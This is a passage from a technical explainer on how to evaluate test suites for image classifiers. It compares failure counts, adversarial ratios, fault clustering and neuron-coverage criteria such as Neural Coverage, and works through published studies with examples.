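An unrealistic image can still be valid. A 7 covered in a faint pattern that no camera would produce still has a clear label, and a classifier that labels it a 1 has made a real error. Riccio and Tonella consider such pixel changes more relevant to security testing, where an attacker may have designed the pattern, than to testing how well a system does its ordinary job. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* likewise describes adversarial inputs as mostly unrealistic and suited to studying robustness rather than accuracy. A tester worried about attackers has good reason to count them.

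An image with no right label is harder to defend as a corner case. An ordinary classifier has to assign one of its labels to every image. Riccio and Tonella point out that an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. Dola and colleagues suggest putting a detector in front of the network to return an error for unsuitable images. Testers would then test the detector on a wide range of strange images, and the network only on images that belong to its task.

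If a system has a detector meant to reject images that aren't digits, a grey square that receives the label "7" is a failure of the whole system, because the detector should have stopped it. Testers should still report it separately from misread digits, since adding more digits to the training data may do nothing to fix it.

### Correcting the count with a sample

Nobody has to inspect every image to correct a count. Suppose an oracle flags 500 images. The tester picks 100 of them at random, and people find that 70 are real errors. The estimate for all 500 is 0.7 × 500 = 350. The usual approximate 95% interval for the share is

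$$0.7 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.7 \pm 0.09$$

This gives 61% to 79%, or roughly 305 to 395 real errors. The interval is slightly too wide because the sample includes a fifth of the flagged images. Correcting for this narrows it to about 310 to 390.

If the 500 images came from 1,000 tested inputs, the correction lowers the adversarial ratio from 50% to about 35%. It can also reverse the ranking of two tools. If a second tool flags only 400 images but 95% of them are real errors, it has found about 380, probably more than the first tool's 350 or so.

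The sample has to be random. The first 100 images that a tool saves may all come from a few seeds, and the most striking examples are even less representative. The checkers should also choose the labels themselves, as in Riccio and Tonella's study, without knowing the classifier's answers. If they are unsure about 10 of the 100 images and find 70 real errors among the rest, the tester can report a range of 350 to 400 real errors, before allowing for sampling error.

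Checking the flagged images can only lower the count. To find errors the oracle missed, people must also check images it passed. Suppose the 500 flagged images came from a test of 10,000, and 2 of 100 randomly chosen unflagged images turn out to be errors. If the same 2% rate holds for all 9,500 unflagged images, the oracle missed about 190 errors. Adding the 350 real errors among the flagged images gives a total of about 540, so the oracle caught about 65% of them. The original count of 500 was close to this total only because the 150 false alarms nearly offset the 190 missed errors.

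The estimate of 190 is very uncertain because it depends on just two images. Its 95% interval runs from about 20 to 670. Finding 20 errors among 1,000 unflagged images would give the same estimate with an interval of roughly 120 to 290. Even if a sample of 100 contained no errors, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean nearly 300 missed errors.

The unflagged group was much smaller in Sekhon and Fleming's experiment, with 483 of 550 inputs flagged and only 67 unflagged. For a typical network, checking a random sample of 100 flagged images and all 67 unflagged ones would have meant labelling 167 images by hand, perhaps an hour's work for one person.

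## How many separate faults lie behind the count?

Even if people check all 500 flagged images and confirm that every one is a real error, the tester still doesn't know whether the classifier has 500 weaknesses or one that the generator triggered 500 times. This is why Pei and colleagues warned against judging tests of vision models by the number of difference-inducing inputs alone.

### How one failure becomes a million

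A network's class scores change gradually as the pixels change, so a failing image usually has many neighbours that fail in the same way. Suppose an altered 7 scores 8.4 for "1" and 8.0 for "7", with the other classes far behind. Suppose also that changing one pixel by one of MNIST's 256 brightness levels, in this image or a very similar one, narrows the gap by at most 0.01. If no pixel is completely black or white, each of the 784 pixels can go up or down a level, which gives 1,568 new images that all still get the wrong label. Changing two pixels at once gives another 1,227,744 images, which also fail because the gap shrinks by at most 0.02. Nobody could tell these images apart by eye, and one repair would probably fix nearly all of them.

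Counting only one corner case per seed removes near-copies of the same seed, but different seeds can share a fault. For example, a hundred different images of the digit nine can all fail because of the same mislabelled training images.

### DeepXplore with and without the coverage term

Pei and colleagues included neuron coverage in DeepXplore's objective mainly to make the difference-inducing inputs more diverse. To test this, they ran the tool on 2,000 random MNIST seeds with the coverage term off ($\lambda_2 = 0$) and on ($\lambda_2 = 1$). They did this three times, measuring coverage with a threshold of 0.25.

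| Run | Coverage term | Differences found | Diversity score | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 871 | 237.9 | 69.4% |
| 1 | On | 776 | 283.3 | 70.6% |
| 2 | Off | 789 | 194.6 | 66.7% |
| 2 | On | 680 | 253.2 | 67.8% |
| 3 | Off | 734 | 170.8 | 68.9% |
| 3 | On | 658 | 182.7 | 70.2% |

With the term turned on, the tool found 10% to 14% fewer differences, but the diversity score rose by 7% to 30%. Pei and colleagues explain that the tool then focuses on finding diverse differences rather than more differences with the same root cause.

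The diversity score is weak evidence for this explanation. It is the average Manhattan distance between the difference-inducing inputs and their seeds, so it doesn't measure how generated images from different seeds differ from each other, or take the wrong labels into account. The experiment also seems to have allowed only changes in brightness, so the distance is 784 times the shift in brightness, apart from pixels that reach the end of the scale. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the increase from 237.9 to 283.3 in the first run means the average shift grew from about 0.30 to 0.36. The generated images were darker or brighter than before, but the classifiers may have mislabeled them for the same reasons.

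The score can mislead. Suppose we darkened 100 images of sevens by 0.3 and the classifier labelled them all "1". The suite would score 235.2. If we instead darkened half of them by 0.1 and brightened the other half by 0.1, and the classifier gave them five different wrong labels, the suite would score only 78.4.

The score also varied a lot between runs. The third run with the coverage term scored lower than either of the first two runs without it. All three pairs moved in the same direction, so the term probably increases the distance, but three pairs are too few to say by how much.

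Pei and colleagues' second argument for coverage is that it should reward a mix of digits, because images of different digits share fewer active neurons. In LeNet-5, where an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average and two images of different digits shared 45.9. However, the 2,000 random seeds already contained all ten digits in similar numbers, and the network can misclassify two sevens for different reasons.

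### Grouping failures into clusters

A more direct approach is to group the failures and count the groups. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues treat each group of similar misclassified images as one fault. They first run the trained classifier on its test images and collect the ones it gets wrong. They do the same with its training images to get more failures.

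They then pass each of these images through VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and record 512 values after its last convolutional layer. These values, called features, describe things such as shapes and colours. They add two numbers for the true label and the wrong label, so each failure becomes a list of 514 numbers.

Points in a space with so many dimensions lie far apart, which makes groups hard to find. A method called UMAP therefore compresses each list into a shorter one in a way meant to keep similar images close together. Finally, an algorithm called HDBSCAN groups the images in each dense region into a cluster and sets aside those in sparse regions as noise.

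The study used six combinations of dataset and network. The last column below shows the average number of test failures per cluster, excluding those removed as noise.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Test failures | Noise | Clusters | Test failures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 87.85% | 1,215 | 58 | 85 | 13.6 |
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 84.5% | 1,542 | 72 | 137 | 10.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 88% | 1,157 | 101 | 141 | 7.5 |
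| CIFAR10, 12-layer network | 82.93% | 1,707 | 56 | 187 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet20 | 86% | 1,384 | 78 | 177 | 7.4 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 88% | 3,009 | 213 | 147 | 19.0 |

By this estimate, there were 7 to 19 failures for every fault, even though the test images were ordinary ones and not found by a search. A generator that makes many altered copies of each seed would probably produce more failures per fault. The MNIST networks were also unusually weak, since the same designs had accuracies above 98% in the DeepXplore paper, so the cluster counts are of little use as estimates for a well-trained classifier.

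### Is a cluster a cause?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested their clusters by retraining. They took the ten largest clusters for each of the two CIFAR10 networks. For each cluster, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15%, repeating this five times with different random splits. Retraining on most of a cluster should fix the rest if its images fail for the same reason, and should help other clusters much less if their failures have other causes.

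The original networks got all of these images wrong. After retraining, the 12-layer network classified between 55% and 80% of the held-out images correctly, depending on the cluster. The average of the ten results is 64.6%, although the paper gives it as 66.64%. Accuracy on the other clusters averaged 27.74%. ResNet20 averaged 69% on the held-out images and 29.8% on the other clusters.

The gap of almost 40 percentage points is good evidence that images in the same cluster share something that affects the classifier. The evidence that different clusters have different causes is weaker. The 12-layer network had 187 clusters, and the paper averages accuracy over all the clusters not used for retraining. If the method had split one fault into two clusters, and retraining on one completely fixed the other, this average would rise by only about 0.4 points. The paper also doesn't report any retraining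 without the extra images. Some failures lie so close to a decision boundary that another round of training might correct them without those images, which may explain part of the 28% to 30%.

The number of clusters also depends on the settings. Suppose twelve failures form three groups of four. If a cluster needs at least three images, the count is three faults. If it needs at least five, the algorithm may merge the groups or label all twelve images as noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried more than 500 configurations for each dataset and network, and chose among them by inspecting heatmaps of the features and using two scores for how compact and well separated the clusters are. These checks favour compact, well-separated clusters, but the failures in such a cluster need not have a single cause.

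Removing noise also removes rare faults. Between 3% and 9% of the test failures in the table belonged to no cluster, and any of them could be the only known example of a serious fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate the total. They accept this because they consider faults that cause frequent errors more important, but the underestimate is harder to accept for a classifier whose rare errors are dangerous. They also acknowledge that retraining validates the clusters only indirectly and that nobody can check the estimated number of faults directly.

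### Do diverse or high-coverage suites find more faults?

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the clusters to test whether a property of a test suite predicts how many faults it finds. They drew 60 random samples of test images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000, and counted the clusters in each sample. They compared these counts with the sample's diversity and its scores on seven coverage criteria.

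Their main measure of diversity, geometric diversity, uses a matrix $V_S$ in which each row holds the VGG-16 features of one image:

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^{T})$$

The diversity of a set of images is the square of the volume that their feature vectors span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1. If the features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the images are more alike and the diversity is 0.36. For two identical images, it is 0.

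The study used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, to measure how each metric related to the number of faults. Geometric diversity had a positive and statistically significant correlation with the number of faults in all 30 combinations of network, dataset and sample size. A simpler measure based on the standard deviation of the features had one in 10 of 30. Across the seven coverage criteria, only 18 of 210 correlations were positive and significant. For neuron coverage, 2 of 30 were.

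The result for diversity is consistent, but the correlations are not strong, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 for the three LeNets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the 12-layer network on CIFAR10. Squaring these values shows that diversity accounts for only about 6% to 15% of the variation in the ranks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expected moderate values because the clusters are only approximate, and they think a better way of identifying faults would give higher correlations.

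A better method could find a weaker correlation between geometric diversity and the number of faults, because both are computed from VGG-16 features. A sample spread widely over those features is more likely to hit many clusters, whatever the real causes of the errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues partly checked for this by clustering the entire test set, including the correctly classified images. In the two networks they examined, the number of these general clusters in a sample had no significant positive correlation with the number of faults. This makes the concern less serious, but a test with features from a different network would be more convincing.

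In the smallest samples, counting faults may also be almost the same as counting failures. A sample of 100 CIFAR10 images contains about 17 failures by the 12-layer network. If these were spread at random over 187 clusters of equal size, they would fall into about 16 different ones. The real clusters vary in size, so more failures would share a cluster, but larger samples are still more informative.

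### Fault counts in studies from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers still use the clustering method. *CAFD* (2026), which presents a tool for selecting test inputs, calls comparisons of failure rates "highly misleading" when the aim is to find faults. It instead counts faults with the procedure of Aghababaeyan and colleagues, including its use of VGG-16 and its manual and numerical checks.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compares the procedure with other combinations of feature-compression and clustering methods, and checks the best combination with heatmaps and retraining. Retraining on 85% of a cluster again helped that cluster more than the others. The paper concludes that each cluster represents a unique fault, but retraining on only three randomly chosen clusters from one of its models is weak evidence for such a general claim.

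*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses a much simpler method that needs no clustering. It defines a fault type as a pair of labels, the true one and the wrong one, so every 7 that the classifier labels "1" has the same type. The method has no settings to tune, and anyone can reproduce its count. But a classifier with ten classes can have at most 90 fault types, whereas clustering gave 137 faults for LeNet-1. Sevens mistaken for ones count as one type even if the cause is a faint top stroke in some and a dark image in others. A single weakness on dark images could also affect every digit and count as dozens of types.

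Fault types can show whether a method keeps finding the same mistake. The 2025 paper ranks test inputs by usefulness and reports that its ranking covered fault types less well than two rankings based on surprise.

*TopoMap* (2025) avoids some of the uncertainty about causes by using mutants, which are models that researchers have deliberately made faulty through known changes. It groups the test inputs by their features and tests whether a few of the groups can distinguish the mutants from the original models better than random inputs can. These artificial faults may not resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training.

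### Crashes and bugs in ordinary software

Software testers have the same problem when a fuzzer produces thousands of crashes, but they can sometimes find out how many bugs caused them. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues did this for cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names in compiled C++ code. They took 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version and ran them on 812 later versions. If an input no longer crashed the program after a particular repair, they attributed the crash to the bug which that repair fixed. They inspected each repair by hand and split one that had fixed several bugs.

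Nine bugs accounted for nearly all the crashes. The fuzzers had counted 57,044 unique crashes, more than 6,300 per bug, because they treat a crash as unique if it runs a new combination of code.

Stack hashing did better. It lists the functions that were running when a program crashed and treats crashes with the same last few functions as duplicates. Using the last three functions, Klees and colleagues got 595 groups, still 66 times the number of bugs.

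| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes |
|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 |
| H | 568 | 1 |
| F | 232 | 15 |
| A | 228 | 9 |
| C | 106 | 24 |
| I | 10 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 2 |

Three bugs caused 98% of the crashes, and every run of the fuzzers found those three. Runs differed in which rare bugs they found, but these hardly affected the number of crashes. The fuzzer AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than its predecessor, AFL, a highly significant difference. It found only slightly more bugs, and that difference was not significant at the usual 5% level.

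Grouping can also hide bugs. About 16% of the stack hashes matched crashes from more than one bug. Both of bug G's hashes also occurred with other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per hash could have thrown away the only evidence of bug G. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey, describes stack hashing as one of the most widely used methods, but its authors knew of no direct test of the assumption that similar crashes have similar causes.

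These figures come from one program, and Klees and colleagues leave open whether other programs behave the same way. *FuzzerAid* (2022) found a similar imbalance. In two hours of fuzzing, some bugs produced more than 2,000 crashes and others fewer than 100. The researchers kept at most 250 crashes per bug to balance the test set for their own grouping method.

Retraining is the closest equivalent to a repair for classifiers, but it is much less precise. A good software patch fixes one bug and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. When Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained their networks on one cluster, more than a quarter of the failures in other clusters also disappeared. The number of faults in a classifier is therefore less certain than the number of bugs in cxxfilt, even if the testers do everything right.

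### 300 failures or 30?

Suppose two suites of 1,000 images test the same digit classifier, and people have confirmed every failure and identified its cause.

| | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 300 | 30 |
| Adversarial ratio | 30% | 3% |
| Separate causes | 3 | 12 |
| Average failures per cause | 100 | 2.5 |

A developer who repaired every cause of failure would make three repairs after using suite A and twelve after using suite B, even though suite A scores ten times higher by both count and ratio. Running suite A's generator for twice as long might produce 600 failures without revealing a fourth cause.

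Suite A also takes more work to understand. Suppose 200 of its failures are nines with bad training labels, 80 are images with a dark background, and 20 are sevens with a bar through the stem. A developer with time to look at 30 images could inspect every failure in suite B and see all twelve causes. A random sample of 30 failures from suite A would include none of the crossed sevens about 11% of the time.

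In practice, the tester would have to estimate the causes, and clustering each suite separately could give the wrong answer. If a cluster needs at least five images, the algorithm might find three faults in suite A and treat most or all of suite B as noise. It would be better to pool the failures from both suites, cluster them once, and count how many clusters contain failures from each suite. Aghababaeyan and colleagues similarly cluster all the known failures before drawing samples. Pooling would not help with causes that only suite B found, so somebody should still look at the images left over as noise.

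Suite B is the better guide to what needs repair, but not necessarily the better test in every respect. If the mislabelled nines cause most of the errors users encounter and suite B missed them, suite A found the more important fault.

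## Does a suite with more adversarial inputs test the model better?

Suppose a suite has 1,000 images and people have confirmed that the classifier fails on 100 of them, so the suite's adversarial ratio is 10%. Deleting the 900 images that the classifier labelled correctly raises the ratio to 100%, but it reveals no new failures. The tester also can no longer use those images to check whether a later version of the classifier still labels them correctly.

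The ratio can also fall when a suite gets better. If a suite has $c$ failures in $n$ tests and the tester adds $k$ tests with $j$ failures, then

$$\frac{c+j}{n+k} > \frac{c}{n} \quad \text{only if} \quad \frac{j}{k} > \frac{c}{n}$$

Adding 200 images with 10 failures to the suite of 1,000 lowers the ratio from 10% to 9.2% (110/1,200), even if those ten failures reveal a fault that nobody knew about.

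A measure is monotonic if adding tests can never lower it. The number of failures is monotonic, provided that the oracle judges each image on its own, but it has no upper limit, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. The ratio has a limit of 100%, but a suite of one failing image already reaches it. Neuron coverage is monotonic and cannot exceed 100%. Much of the research on whether adversarial inputs improve a suite compares them with coverage of this kind.

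### Adversarial images raise coverage, but so do ordinary ones

In the 2018 DeepGauge experiments, Ma and colleagues measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then added adversarial images and measured it again. Coverage rose for most of their criteria. They took this as a sign that a suite with higher coverage may be more likely to detect defects.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) object in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that such comparisons don't control for the number of images. The larger suite contains the smaller one, so its coverage can't be lower, whatever images were added.

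One experiment used a ResNet-20 network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10. Its criterion, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of each neuron's outputs during training into equal sections and measures the share of sections that a test suite reaches. A random half of the test images reached 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, but adding the other 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%. The result comes from one old network and one criterion, but it shows that a rise in coverage need not be due to the added images being adversarial.

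In a related criticism, Li and co-authors argued in 2019 that the failures credited to high coverage more likely came from a search aimed at adversarial images, according to *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020). The same objection applies to Sekhon and Fleming's triplets.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, varied the coverage term directly. They started from two standard attacks. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes repeated steps that increase the model's error while keeping the change to the image within a fixed limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack, or CW, looks for a small change that produces a wrong label. To each attack they added a term that rewards even activity within a layer.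 For CW, the attack then minimises

$$c\,L(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_p + \lambda \sum_l D\big(out_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to image $x$, $L$ is low when the model gives a wrong label, and $c$ sets the weight of $L$. $D$ measures how far the outputs of layer $l$ are from the uniform distribution $U$, in which every neuron is equally active. A larger $\lambda$ pushes inactive neurons to fire, which raises neuron coverage.

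Harel-Canada and colleagues made 2,095 suites by varying the network (six classifiers and two steering networks), the attack, the targeted layer and the settings. Each suite began with 100 images, with every class equally represented. At an activation threshold of 0.2, the altered images had 17.2% higher neuron coverage than the originals on average (a relative increase).

They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the suites: attack success, naturalness and variety. Attack success is the share of altered images that the model gets wrong, so it is an adversarial ratio over the images in the suite. They measured naturalness with two automatic scores from research on image generators. They measured variety by how evenly the model's answers were spread over the possible labels, so a suite has no variety if the model answers "8" to every image.

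| Property | Strong positive correlation with neuron coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Variety of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a general target, but weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's abstract that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects detected. Only correlations of at least 0.7 counted as strong, and most of the correlations with attack success were weak, whether positive or negative. For ResNet56, the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.59 for both attacks at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. For a small digit classifier under PGD, it was −0.52 at the same two thresholds. The relationship therefore depends on the network, and Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they found a lack of correlation, not causation.

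Raising $\lambda$, the weight on the coverage term, had a clearer effect. Average attack success fell from 65% with the term off to 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at a weight of 100,000. Higher coverage did not necessarily cause the drop, because a larger weight also makes producing a wrong label count for less in the search. Either way, a tester who only wants a high ratio would do better with the coverage term off. DeepXplore likewise found fewer differences with its coverage term on.

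About 23% of the suites, or roughly 480, had an attack success of 100%. They all get the highest possible score on the adversarial ratio, regardless of how unnatural their images are or how often the model repeats the same wrong answer.

### Coverage and robustness

Two other groups asked whether coverage correlates with model robustness. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, giving them 100 networks in total.

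They calculated eight coverage criteria and two measures of robustness for every network. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image can change before the model might label it differently, and the Lipschitz constant bounds how much the model's output can change for a given change in the input. The training, attacks and measurements took more than 6,000 GPU hours.

Dong and colleagues compared the measures with Kendall's correlation, which is calculated from pairs of networks. If the network with higher coverage is also more robust in 60 pairs out of 100, and less robust in the other 40, the correlation is 0.2. They found only limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and concluded that improving coverage does not help improve robustness.

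Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They retrained eight classifiers of digits, house numbers and small photographs ten times each, adding 250 adversarial images to the training set before each retraining. They chose the images for the coverage they would add. Coverage rose on every criterion, but none of the eleven measures of robustness improved steadily. The correlations between coverage and these measures ranged from about −0.4 to 0.4.

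Both experiments mainly measure the effect of retraining. A suite could be excellent at finding errors and still be poor training material, so the experiments do not settle whether high coverage makes a better test. All of these networks are also old.

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues changed the gradient attack to limit the change in coverage while it searched. It still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every model. A generator can therefore produce a suite with a nearly perfect adversarial ratio while hardly exercising anything new inside the network, at least as these coverage criteria measure it.

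They also compared 1,000 images from DeepHunter, which uses coverage, with 1,000 from PGD, which does not. PGD had the higher share of misclassified images on seven of the eight networks. On one house-number classifier, the shares were 61.7% for DeepHunter and 100% for PGD. If this share measured the quality of a suite, PGD would have made DeepHunter nearly redundant.

Retraining results suggest that a higher adversarial ratio does not make a suite a better test. After retraining on images from coverage-guided tools, the three house-number classifiers correctly labelled 78% to 84% of DeepHunter's images, but at most 1.1% of the images from a PGD attack. After training against PGD, they correctly labelled 45% to 51% of the PGD images, but did about five percentage points worse than the original models on DeepHunter's images. The two generators seem to expose different weaknesses, so a suite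 of PGD images with an adversarial ratio of 100% could miss problems with blur, brightness or rotation that DeepHunter finds at a lower ratio.

### Five hundred suites of equal size

To remove the effect of suite size, Chen and colleagues compared only suites with the same number of inputs. They used nine combinations of dataset and network, most of them for image classification. For each combination, they generated as many attacked inputs as there were ordinary test inputs. They then built 500 suites for each combination, attack method and suite size (100, 500 or 1,000 inputs), mixing the two kinds of input in a random proportion in each suite.

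Chen and colleagues call every attacked input "adversarial", even if the attack failed, so they also measured the share of inputs on which the model was wrong. Suppose a suite has 350 ordinary images and 150 attacked ones. If the model misclassifies 6% of the ordinary images and 90% of the attacked ones, it makes 21 + 135 = 156 errors. Attacked images then make up 30% of the suite, while the model is wrong on 31.2% of all the images.

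They tested seven coverage criteria against both shares. Five were structural, meaning they measure which neurons, or which parts of a neuron's range, a suite reaches. These generally did not have even a moderate positive correlation with either share. The best of the five counted neurons that exceeded their highest output on the training data.

The other two criteria divide the range of surprise values into 1,000 sections and measure how many a suite reaches. The version based on probability density had a moderate to extremely strong correlation on more than half of the nine combinations. Chen and colleagues consider this approach more promising, although it was unstable and its parameters are hard to set.

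The weak result for structural coverage may partly reflect how coverage responds to a mix of ordinary and attacked images. Ordinary images reach the ordinary parts of each neuron's range, and attacked images may reach unusual parts, so a half-and-half suite could have higher coverage than a suite of only one kind. Coverage would then rise and fall as the share of attacked images grew, and its overall correlation with that share could be close to zero. Coverage would still be measuring a real property of the suite other than its adversarial ratio.

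### A circular argument

Most researchers who proposed a coverage criterion supported it by showing that it responds to adversarial images. Testers then used such criteria to guide generators, and treated the resulting adversarial images as evidence that the criteria worked. Sekhon and Fleming reasoned this way about their triplets.

Judging a criterion by adversarial images and then judging a suite by that criterion is circular, because it assumes that a suite with many adversarial images is good. Nobody has checked whether such a suite tests the model better in any other sense.

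Holding suite size constant corrects one error in this argument, but the argument remains circular. Chen and colleagues still define a suite's effectiveness as its share of attacked or misclassified inputs. The favourable result for surprise shows that attacked images tend to produce unusual activations, which the criterion was built to detect. Once the images have labels, a tester can calculate the share of errors directly. A coverage criterion is useful only if it works before the labels are available or gives information that the share of errors does not.

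### Neural Coverage

The same disagreement about what a good suite is lies behind a more recent dispute. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argue that neuron coverage discards too much information by reducing each output to "active" or "inactive", and that it ignores how neurons work together. Their alternative, Neural Coverage, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary over the test suite:

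$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} \left| cov_l(i,j) \right|$$

Here $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. The covariance $cov_l(i,j)$ is positive if the outputs of neurons $i$ and $j$ tend to rise together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The term $cov_l(i,i)$ is the variance of neuron $i$'s output, which is its average squared distance from the mean. The criterion does not require a threshold.

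Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) reply in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this is not a proper coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, proposed a rival criterion, the surprise measure, in 2018, but their objection is easy to check. If two images give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

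Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem, so they update the score only when it rises. With this rule, the same four images can score 100 or 62.5, depending on the order of the tests. If the images with ±10 come first, the score reaches 100 and the other two don't change it. If the images with ±5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling the CIFAR10 and ImageNet test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Two suites with very different scores would still rank the same way, but a 5% difference on ImageNet could come from the shuffling alone.

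Their requirements also apply to the measures used for corner cases, assuming a fixed set of images and a fixed oracle:

| Measure | Can adding tests lower it? | Upper limit | Does the order of the tests matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | No | None | No |
| Adversarial ratio | Yes | 100% | No |
| Neuron coverage | No | 100% | No |
| Neural Coverage, by its formula | Yes | None | No |
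| Neural Coverage, updated only when it rises | No | None | Yes |

Yuan and colleagues advise developers to raise the score as far as they can, without aiming for a maximum value. Kim and colleagues answer that this gives developers no way to decide when to stop, but they accept that the score can still help guide a generator.

They have two further objections to the formula. It adds up all the layers, and in their experiments the last layer always contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score says little about the others. The sum also hides which neurons vary together. Consider these two covariance matrices for three neurons:

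$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Neuron 2 is linked to both of the others on the left, while only neurons 1 and 3 are linked on the right. The absolute values add up to 16 in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 on the left and 48 on the right. The determinant is slower to compute, and they acknowledge that it would not make the score monotonic or give it an upper limit.

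### Should a suite of successful attacks score higher?

The larger disagreement is over how to judge a coverage criterion. Nobody knows the true coverage of a suite, so Yuan and colleagues chose pairs of suites and decided in advance which should score higher. One rule was that a suite of successful attacks should score higher than the ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. The table shows how much coverage each CIFAR10 suite added beyond that of the training images. Neuron coverage is given in percentage points, and Neural Coverage has no unit.

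| Network | Criterion | Ordinary test images | CW attacks | PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Neuron coverage | 2.15 | 0.90 | 1.43 |
| | Neural Coverage | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 |
| VGG16 | Neuron coverage | 2.49 | 0.20 | 1.69 |
| | Neural Coverage | 403.9 | 931.0 | 4,749.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | Neuron coverage | 1.57 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| | Neural Coverage | 0.6 | 0.9 | 13.6 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage cannot measure how well a suite reveals faults, while Neural Coverage can. Kim and colleagues reject the rule that a suite with more adversarial inputs tests the model better. In ordinary software, a single test that crashes a program usually covers less code than a large suite in which every test passes. Likewise, a suite of only edge cases may reveal many failures while leaving most normal behaviour untested. On this view, neuron coverage may have ranked the suites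 correctly.

Kim and colleagues have the better argument. If a suite with more failures must always have higher coverage, then coverage only counts failures indirectly, and a tester can't use it to find what the failures leave untested. They recommend that a suite contain normal, boundary, corner and adversarial cases, so a suite with an adversarial ratio of 100% would be incomplete by their standard.

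Yuan and colleagues' second rule was meant to show whether a criterion responds to faults or only to strange pixels. They applied adversarial changes to 1,000 test images but kept only the changes that left the model's prediction the same. They expected this suite to score above zero but below the 10,000 ordinary test images, since it was a tenth the size and contained no successful attacks. Neural Coverage gave this order for all three networks and both attacks, while the criteria that count outputs outside the training range never did.

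Kim and colleagues challenged the assumption that a suite with no adversarial inputs is weak. Using a tool that imitates developers' mistakes, they made 101 mutants, or deliberately faulty versions, of a CIFAR10 classifier. A suite kills a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original model. The ordinary test set killed 44 mutants, and a suite of altered images that had not changed the original model's answers killed 46.

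A difference of two mutants is far too small to show that the altered images are better. The researchers also seem to have altered the whole test set instead of 1,000 images, so the experiment does not directly test the order that Yuan and colleagues assumed. But it shows that images can be useful tests without being successful attacks. Kim and colleagues explain that the changes push images closer to a decision boundary, where a later version of the model may make mistakes.

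Kim and colleagues do not discuss the adversarial ratio, but it would be 0% for the altered images, because an oracle that looks for changed answers would find no adversarial examples among them. The altered images still detected about as many artificial faults as the ordinary test set.

A third rule concerned diversity. Yuan and colleagues expected a suite of 10,000 noisy copies of 100 test images to score below the 10,000 original test images. They also made a suite ten times as large from 100 images, and most older criteria gave it the highest score. They concluded that these criteria respond more to the number of images than to their diversity.

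Kim and colleagues object that noisy copies may produce varied neuron outputs. They compared how often each level of neuron output occurred in different suites. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images were very close to the full CIFAR10 test set, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster of similar images were more than 100 times further away. So the choice of original images matters, but two suites can have similar outputs on average even if one contains far fewer different objects. The objection to a universal ranking is fair, but a suite with 100 different photographs still can't reveal a problem with an object that appears in none of them.

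### Many failures, or a large share of them

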